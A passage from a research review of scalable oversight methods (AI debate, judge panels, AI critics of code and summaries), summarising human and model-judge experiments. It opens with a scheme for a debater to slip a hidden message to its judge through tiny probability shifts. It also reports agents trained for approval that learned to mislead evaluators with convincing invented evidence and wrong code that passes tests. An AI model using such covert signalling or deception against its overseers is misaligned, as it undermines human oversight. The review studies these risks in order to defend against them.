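Their model uses the doubly-efficient protocol for variable judgements, in which Alice reports a probability at each step and Bob objects if it is clearly wrong. Alice shifts all her reports slightly up if her hidden message is "yes" and slightly down if it is "no". Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts hardly affect who wins. When the result is not very sensitive to individual judgements (K = 1), the proof covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points. One such shift gives the judge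 almost no information, but the information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, so a debate with millions of steps could convey much of the message.

As a partial remedy, they let Bob object when a run of reports is all shifted in the same direction. Longer runs expose smaller shifts but give the judge more to check. Their theorem needs runs of more than 256 steps for the shifts that were previously safe for Alice.

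Holland and colleagues measure only how much information reaches the judge, not whether it misleads anyone. Still, an overseer who judges many products from one agent could form a belief in one debate that distorts the verdict in the next. Scoring each verdict separately wouldn't reveal where that belief came from.

### When a jury helps

The classic argument for using several judges to guard against the weaknesses of one is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But on questions where each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%. A larger jury does worse on such questions, and dishonest debaters have an incentive to steer towards them.

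Human and model judges both show signs of shared weaknesses. In the experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most human judges sided with the biased debater. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the model judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 conditions.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If K judges have the same error rate and the correlation between any two judges' errors is c, the panel is worth about K / (1 + (K − 1)c) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8. In the same study, the best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points better than its best single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single model did better than the whole panel, because the weaker judges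 mostly repeated one another's mistakes and outvoted it.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that even juries made up of different models did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some known biases are easier to address. One of the stronger judges in that study changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and a developer can reduce the effect of that bias by randomising the order.

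When a bias is unknown, a varied jury helps if no single argument can mislead most of its members. Suppose nine judges have three different weaknesses, each shared by three judges. An argument that exploits one weakness wins three votes, and the other six judges can outvote them. If Alice can exploit two weaknesses in the same argument, she wins six votes and the verdict. To choose a jury that prevents this, a developer would need to know which judges fail on which questions, and *SLMJury* points out that this information isn't available once the judges are in use.

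## Experiments in which people judge debates

Since 2022, researchers have tried to measure how often people side with the truth after reading a debate, something theorems about debate can't establish. The experiments usually use questions with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who hadn't read the whole text choose the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with and without the arguments. These exchanges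 may have been too short to pursue a disputed point.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used longer debates and better debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. As usual with QuALITY, only the debaters had read the science fiction story, and the software marked their short quotations from it as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which they assigned each consultant an answer at random.

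Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimate that someone who had read the story would be right about 92.5% of the time. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The evidence for the 10-point difference is modest (p = 0.04), and the researchers introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, when the mix of debaters had changed.

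Adding an opposing debater helped most against dishonesty. Consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in about half of all mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The mistakes in debates look easier to fix. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 33%, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to reply.

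When GPT-4 took over the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges did better when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. This suggests that an opponent adds little until the agent can deceive a judge who hears it alone.

### More persuasive debaters

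In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues improved GPT-4-Turbo's arguments by having it write 16 versions of each and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 people as judges, kept the best 21 after a training and test phase, and gave them five weeks of practice. Each person then received 47 questions about stories they couldn't read. Models also served as judges.

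| Judge | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People who read finished debates judged them as accurately as people who could ask the debaters questions after each round. Judges who chose wrongly usually did so because the honest debater had argued weakly, often by picking poor quotations.

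Khan and colleagues also tested whether better persuaders make judges less accurate. They created 20 debaters of varying skill from four models and measured how often each one won before a model judge. Debaters that won more often led the judge to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped them more when defending the right answer. But in consultancy, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate results fit Irving and colleagues' claim that agents trained to win should do best by telling the truth.

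The evidence for this is limited. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so its accuracy in consultancy was bound to be close to chance. Choosing the best of 16 arguments also applies much weaker optimization pressure than training, which can try millions. The models had also already received training that encourages honesty, so they may not have tried very hard to mislead.

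### How much of the gain came from the hidden text

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question answered correctly 60% of the time. Hearing from a single advocate who had read the story, and who argued for the wrong answer half the time, raised accuracy by 18 points. Adding an opponent raised it by 10 more, so the single advocate accounted for almost two-thirds of the total gain. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their judges nearly always began close to 50%, a single advocate added about 24 points, and an opponent added about 10 more.

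Even those last 10 points depend on the hidden text. An honest debater can refute a false claim about a story by quoting the passage that contradicts it, and the judge knows the quotation is genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell which was real.

To find out what an opponent contributes without this help, researchers need judges who could in principle know everything the debaters know. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, DeepMind researchers tried this with weaker models as judges and found no benefit from debate.

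### Claims people already have beliefs about

An overseer judging a research plan or a policy report usually has prior opinions, some of which will be wrong, whereas nobody has a prior opinion about what happens in an obscure science fiction story.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream and sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Each person judged several claims, so the 448 debate sessions came from only about 50 people. The 7-point gain is much smaller than the gains in experiments with hidden stories, although these judges knew more at the start.

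Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar topics and had each person judge only one debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each pair related to a broader belief, either true or false. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to accept the false statement that the United States only funded research on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The United States actually banned such flights.

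In total, 507 people took part in five experiments. Each person first stated a general belief, chose between two specific statements, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In the main experiment, 92 people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and the one defending the false statement had to stay consistent with the false general belief. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people questioned a single copy of Opus 4.5 instead of reading a debate.

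Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). The number of people who were correct went from 38 to 53, because 19 corrected a mistake and 4 abandoned a right answer. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, because 16 people corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer. Confidence rose by 10 points in debate and 16 in consultancy.

The 16-point gain in accuracy probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and people who guess badly once will on average do better if they guess again. Two more groups, totalling 232 people, read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. They started at 52.0% and 50.5%, and the debate raised their accuracy by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Together, the three groups went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points. The larger sample also gives better evidence that people ended up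 above chance, because the first group got only 53 out of 92 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests the debate may also have changed their broader beliefs. But the uncertainty range is 49% to 67%, so the result could be due to chance.

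### Votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether juries of people do better. They grouped existing verdicts into 72 three-person juries whose members had read the same debate. The majority was right in 31 juries before the debate and in 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these numbers to 33 and 47 (65.3%), the best result of any method they tried with people.

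This is close to the 63% that Condorcet's theorem predicts for three independent judges, each right 58.6% of the time. Shared mistakes remained a problem. With confidence weighting, groups were right 86% of the time when most members had begun with the true general belief and 44% of the time when most had begun with the false one.

Discussion didn't improve on this. When 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose 5 points. In a separate group of 105 people, talking with two models that argued opposite sides raised accuracy by 3 points, but that increase could easily be chance. A developer with three judges should probably collect their verdicts before letting them talk.

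### The same debates before model judges

The debates had mixed effects when models were the judges. When they were not told what to believe, most models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debates had less room to help. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

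To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold the false general belief. Sonnet 4 judges given this instruction fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates, while those told to hold the true belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold the false belief, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because each judge was told to hold its belief but to revise it for strong enough reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may have found the argument weak or may have been following instructions.

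Adding judges didn't reliably improve accuracy. Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three, and making three copies of Sonnet 4 reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Members of the mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models produced the benefit.

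### Debates in which one side uses rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tests what happens when one debater deliberately exploits weaknesses in human judgment. Each of 369 human judges read one debate about a detective mystery, in which one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story and instructions not to invent facts, while the judges learned the facts only from the debate.

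The researchers produced an ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to add unnecessary length, technical jargon or a logical fallacy, or to keep returning to facts raised at the start. Each trick appeared equally often on the culprit's side and the innocent suspect's side. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one.

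The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six models before showing it to people. They kept it only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the side using the trick and moved none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model. Debates selected this way are a reasonable imitation of what an agent trained against a model judge would write, but not of ordinary bad writing.

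Only 30% of people correctly named the side using a trick. These people chose that side less often than others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Nearly half of the people who read an ordinary debate also reported noticing a bias.

People were right about the culprit in 37 of the 72 ordinary debates, or 51%, so they were close to guessing even without the tricks. Accuracy across all debates was 51.5%. The tricks didn't change the average because the researchers gave them to both sides equally often.

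Speaking order may be part of the problem. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two that judges found easiest, so these results can't separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

People's accuracy varied with the reasons they gave for their verdicts. In a story about a stolen necklace, heel marks in the carpet implicated a guest in pointed shoes, but the other side of the debate stressed that a different guest wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Everyone had access to the decisive clue, the heel marks, but many gave more weight to the pockets.

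### Why the two studies disagree

| | Carro and colleagues | *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate and judged its question | 324 | 369 |
| Material | 100 pairs of statements | 4 detective stories |
| Verdict before the debate | Yes | No |
| What the wrong side had to do | Defend a false claim about the world | Reinterpret facts both sides accepted |
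| Accuracy after the debate | 58.6% | 51.5% |

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Carro and colleagues measured whether people's judgments improved after reading a debate, while the detective study measured whether style moved their verdicts. A debate could improve people's judgments overall even if style influenced them. The detective study also has no verdicts from before the debates, so we can't tell whether the debates helped. The researchers had deliberately chosen the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story were most likely to blame, so the judges might have been right less than 50% of the time with the story alone.

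The difference in final accuracy probably has more to do with the kind of lie. In the supersonic example, one copy of Opus 4.5 had to argue that the United States could hardly have banned an aircraft that didn't work. Its opponent could reply that Concorde carried passengers from 1976, and anyone who vaguely remembers Concorde can settle the matter. In the detective stories, both sides accept the heel marks and the large pockets, and the judge has to decide which clue matters more. A lie is easier to refute when a single fact contradicts it, but many important judgments about research plans or designs look more like the detective stories.

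This would also help explain the 88% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where a verified quotation could expose a lie directly. Their judges also had weeks of practice, while those in the two 2026 studies were recruited online and judged one debate each, with a single practice round in the detective study. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the rhetorical tricks to Carro and colleagues' debates and recording verdicts before and after. If accuracy still rose when only the dishonest side used the tricks, that would be much better evidence for debate than either study provides.

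### What 58% accuracy is worth in training

Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever a person prefers its answer, and people pick the true answer over a false one 58% of the time. Training still favours the truth, because lying earns the reward only 42% of the time. But each verdict carries so little information that the developer would need about 100 independent verdicts on every question for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Three would be enough if judges were right 88% of the time.

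Collecting more verdicts would not always help, because the judges' mistakes in Carro and colleagues' data varied with their prior beliefs. After reading a debate, people who started with the true general belief were right 70% of the time, and those who started with the false one were right 44% of the time. A majority of 100 people who started with the false belief would be right only about one time in nine. On questions where most judges share a false belief, training would therefore teach the agent to give the false answer. The overall figure of 58% also depends on the mix of judges, since the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs.

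A developer could discard verdicts from unsure judges. In one pool of Carro and colleagues' participants, keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. The same cut-off raised accuracy to 94% in Khan and colleagues' debates and kept 65% of the questions. In the detective study, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The developer would therefore first have to test whether confidence predicts accuracy on similar questions with known answers.

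Rhetoric could also remove the honest debater's small advantage. If a dishonest debater gained 8.6 points from style alone, a 58% chance of a right verdict would fall to about 49%, and the dishonest debater would win slightly more often than the honest one. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different experiments. An honest debater trained the same way would probably learn the same tricks, and nobody has yet tested people on debates where both sides use them.

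## Experiments in which people check finished work with AI help

Someone who checks a program or a report usually has a single piece of work to accept or reject, with no debate to read. If a critic lists possible faults, the person has to decide which are real and whether the critic missed any.

### Recent tests on papers and programs

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews that models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 had written of papers from Nature-family journals. Some reviews reported faults in the code behind a paper. One such fault, if real, made the paper's core data wrong, but a scientist commented that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out".

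A weaker overseer needs this kind of help, but the scientists didn't always confirm what the models told them. One thought a model's claim seemed correct but had not read all of the code. Another checked three claims about a paper by asking Claude Code, an AI programming tool. One of those claims came from Claude 4.5, so that check was hardly independent.

These comments don't show whether reviewers with AI help catch more faults overall. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this by planting issues in programs. Reviewers who started from an automated review found no more of the planted issues than reviewers who worked without one. ChatGPT, which wrote the automated reviews, had missed some of the most serious issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes what may be the same experiment. The AI reviews changed where expert developers looked, so the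 developers reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones. The reviews also saved them no time.

An AI critic's list of comments can draw a reviewer's attention away from the rest of the program. If the critic misses the worst bug, the list may make the reviewer less likely to find it. To measure this, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers with and without the list find the flaws that the critic missed.

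Developers also turn down most of what AI reviewers propose. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been right, so these figures don't measure how often the reviewers were correct.

### Critics for summaries

Earlier experiments used weaker models but recorded more about what the critic and the person each contributed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One summary wrongly placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

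Paid labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from an AI model. With help they found about 50% more flaws, mostly minor ones, and took only slightly longer. Because labellers might have believed bad critiques, the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the deliberate flaw in each. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The people who wrote these summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help did not make labellers noticeably less accurate.

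Even with the critic's help, labellers missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time. If an agent gained 1 point whenever a misleading summary got past the labeller, the penalty for a detected flaw would have to exceed 2.7 points without the critic, or 1.2 points with it, for cheating to lose points on average. This improvement would last only until the agent learned which flaws the critic overlooks.

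Saunders and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in more than 30% of the best model's. Better models make fewer mistakes, which explains some of the difference. But even when labellers had found a flaw, critics had more trouble writing a helpful critique of a larger model's summary. Critics improved with size faster than this difficulty grew, so larger models were better at criticising their own flawed work. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as adding numbers and alphabetising words. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental and did not know whether it would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained by reinforcement learning.

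The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they did not explain. Saunders and colleagues asked them whether a summary had a flaw and, separately, what the flaw was. The gap between recognising a bad summary and saying what was wrong with it did not clearly shrink in larger models. This is a failure of informed oversight even though the model has no incentive to hide flaws. The overseer could use the model's yes-or-no answer, but would have to take it on trust.

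### Critics for programs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written programs and described each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered programs, and because they had inserted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should mention. To make the bugs harder to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts.

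Other contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes writing each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. Raters preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The contractors tended to write shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

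CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this by favouring longer or shorter critiques. Longer ones caught more real bugs but included more false reports, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training an agent.

In another test, contractors started from the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often kept or deleted comments but added new ones less often. The resulting critiques were about as complete as the critic's own and contained fewer invented bugs. The critic therefore found most of the bugs, and the contractors mainly filtered its comments. This arrangement can work for an overseer who couldn't have found the bugs alone, but the overseer must still be able to recognise invented ones.

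McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, no more than the second contractor found, though it would still save time by showing people where to look. There was also no independent record of which answers were flawed, so the critiques may have led some contractors to give lower ratings than the answers deserved.

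The programs in this study were short, and the critic had only one turn, so nobody could question it. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better agents, but they did not train an agent on the assisted verdicts. They warned that a critic could introduce a new bias, and that training could make the agent worse if that bias were consistent.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

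A person can also ask a model questions instead of reading a fixed list of faults. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an assistant answered more questions correctly than either they or the assistant did alone. They developed ways to guard against its mistakes. Some asked for definitions and facts before asking for the answer, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others started a new chat for each option, asked whether that option was true or false, and looked for inconsistencies.

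Help also made people more confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57.2% to 75.4%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the researchers combined four people's answers, weighted by confidence, the group had the maximum possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions. It was right on 81% of those, so about 16 wrong answers would not have been flagged for review.

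The software also told participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn how to question the assistant effectively. An overseer doesn't get this feedback on questions with no known answers. Participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work, but they may have settled on good strategies early.

### When training rewards approval

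None of these assistants had been trained against the person they were helping. Wen and colleagues, however, trained agents to win approval, then measured how often evaluators misjudged the agents' work. For questions about stories, they tried both the reward model that imitated human verdicts on arguments and one that had learned general preferences from a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

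| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong products they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, although they had the story and three minutes to check it. For programs, the evaluators' error rate rose by about as much as their approval rate, while the share of correct programs barely changed. So nearly all the extra approvals must have been for incorrect programs.

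Evaluators checked the trained agent's programs at least as carefully as the untrained agent's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained agent's wrong programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the untrained agent's typically failed the first one. The trained agent's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. On the story questions, the trained agent invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

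Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the agent trained for approval.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the stories so short that the agent could not have answered about 86–88% of the questions from the text it saw. The reward models saw no story. When they reran the original setup, the agent answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Training on programs also cut off about a third of the prompts and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

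Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both it and the agent the full story. They also used a newer agent and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original agent's had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer agent, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the agent couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the only reason for the original pattern. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people.

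The error rates in the table still measure how well people judged those agents. They are much weaker evidence about what standard training does, because an agent that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound right. A strong agent with a weaker overseer, by contrast, can find the answer, but the overseer may lack the information to reward it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues didn't test that combination, because they either gave the story to both the agent and the reward model or cut it for both. If an agent with the full story still learned to mislead a judge that didn't have it, the original warning would apply directly to scalable oversight.

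### Persuasion without an opponent

Current models can be very persuasive without any special training against a judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a persuader argued for a position on a British policy question, and the listener rated agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

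Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems lost their advantage over debaters who had since received coaching.

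The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false. The AI systems' effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but a judge gives a verdict straight away, before the effect has faded.

Each conversation had only one persuader, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so the results measure influence and not how often people came to believe something false. They don't show that AI debaters would mislead a judge who hears both sides. Two equally fast systems could produce the same volume of argument, and each could point out the other's false claims. We don't know whether listeners would then trust the speaker less, because nobody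 in these conversations argued the other side.

The results suggest that a human critic would struggle to answer an AI agent in a live exchange with no limit on length. A limit like the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' debates could reduce the AI's advantage, but it would also make it harder to give an honest explanation that needs more words.

A critic's list of faults might influence people in the same way. CriticGPT's longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. If reviewers respond to the number of claims, a long list could persuade them to reject sound work, and a developer who rewarded a critic whenever reviewers agreed with it could unintentionally train it to write longer lists.

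## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model as the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to models, far too many for volunteers to replace. Researchers can also choose how much weaker the judge is, and rerun the experiment when they change a rule.

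Using models in place of human judges has drawbacks. Developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, so Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are unfamiliar with weighing two opposing arguments. Their model judges often favoured an answer for its position, whether first or second. Model judges can also be more gullible than people, like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment that usually believed the consultant. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates that helped people had mixed effects on models. A disappointing result may therefore be due to the particular judge, and an encouraging one may not carry over to people, who get tired and run out of time.

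In all the studies below, researchers prompt existing models to argue, criticise or judge, without training any, and compare the verdicts with known answers.

### Debate with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues used nine sets of questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. In three sets, only the debaters could read a text that helped with the question. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information. The last set included images. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the arguments, and four models served as judges.

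On questions about a text hidden from the judge, debate made three of the four judges more accurate than either consultancy or the question alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than with the question alone. Every judge did best when it could read the text.

Debate also beat consultancy on the text-only questions where nothing was hidden. But it did not consistently beat a judge who heard no arguments.

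| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think the two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself.

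Quotations probably explain much of the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiment, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations with arguments did. When nothing is hidden from the judge, they have to follow the debaters' reasoning.

In an analysis of 24 mistakes by the strongest judge, 12 were on logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge, not the honest debater, had failed to do what the theorems about debate require. The other 12 mistakes were on questions about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had argued for a reading that suited its answer.

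Letting the judge reason step by step did not improve its verdicts and sometimes made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges may have relied more on their own reasoning than on the debaters' better reasoning.

### Why accuracy can hide a bad incentive

An agent that can choose its answer will usually argue for the one it believes. Kenton and colleagues call this setup open consultancy when the agent argues alone and open debate when an opponent has to defend the other answer. Judges caught the agent's wrong answers much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they were somewhat less likely to believe its correct ones.

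Since the agent was usually right, these effects roughly cancelled out when no text was hidden, and open consultancy was more accurate when a text was hidden. Accuracy alone would therefore give a developer no reason to prefer open debate. But judges in open consultancy found the agent about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes.

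Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe an extreme case of this, a judge who believes whatever the agent says. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But the judge would reward the agent just as much for lying as for telling the truth.

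They propose measuring how much more an agent earns by telling the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes an honest agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

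Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini judged stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The researchers report a version of the measure that equals twice the gap between the two probabilities, so the maximum score is 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge ignores the agent | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
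| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to be honest, but it did only slightly better than ignoring the agent, and the test used only one judge and fairly easy questions. Consultancy did so badly that beating it means little. The researchers attribute this to the conversation between judge and consultant, which gave the consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. However, they also gave consultants different instructions, telling them that their arguments did not have to be correct, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

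The measure also depends on how well current models lie when told to. An agent that had learned during training to deceive might lie much better.

### When a critic is worth listening to

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, paired strong models with weaker judges from the same family to find the conditions under which debate helps. A strong model proposed a solution, and a strong model acting as critic said whether it agreed and why. The two could then exchange rebuttals before the judge ruled on the solution. The judge saw the same problem as the debaters.

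The first version of the study covered competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. An update in June 2026 added competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "correct" and "wrong" verdicts.

| Task, strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
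|---|---|---|---|---|
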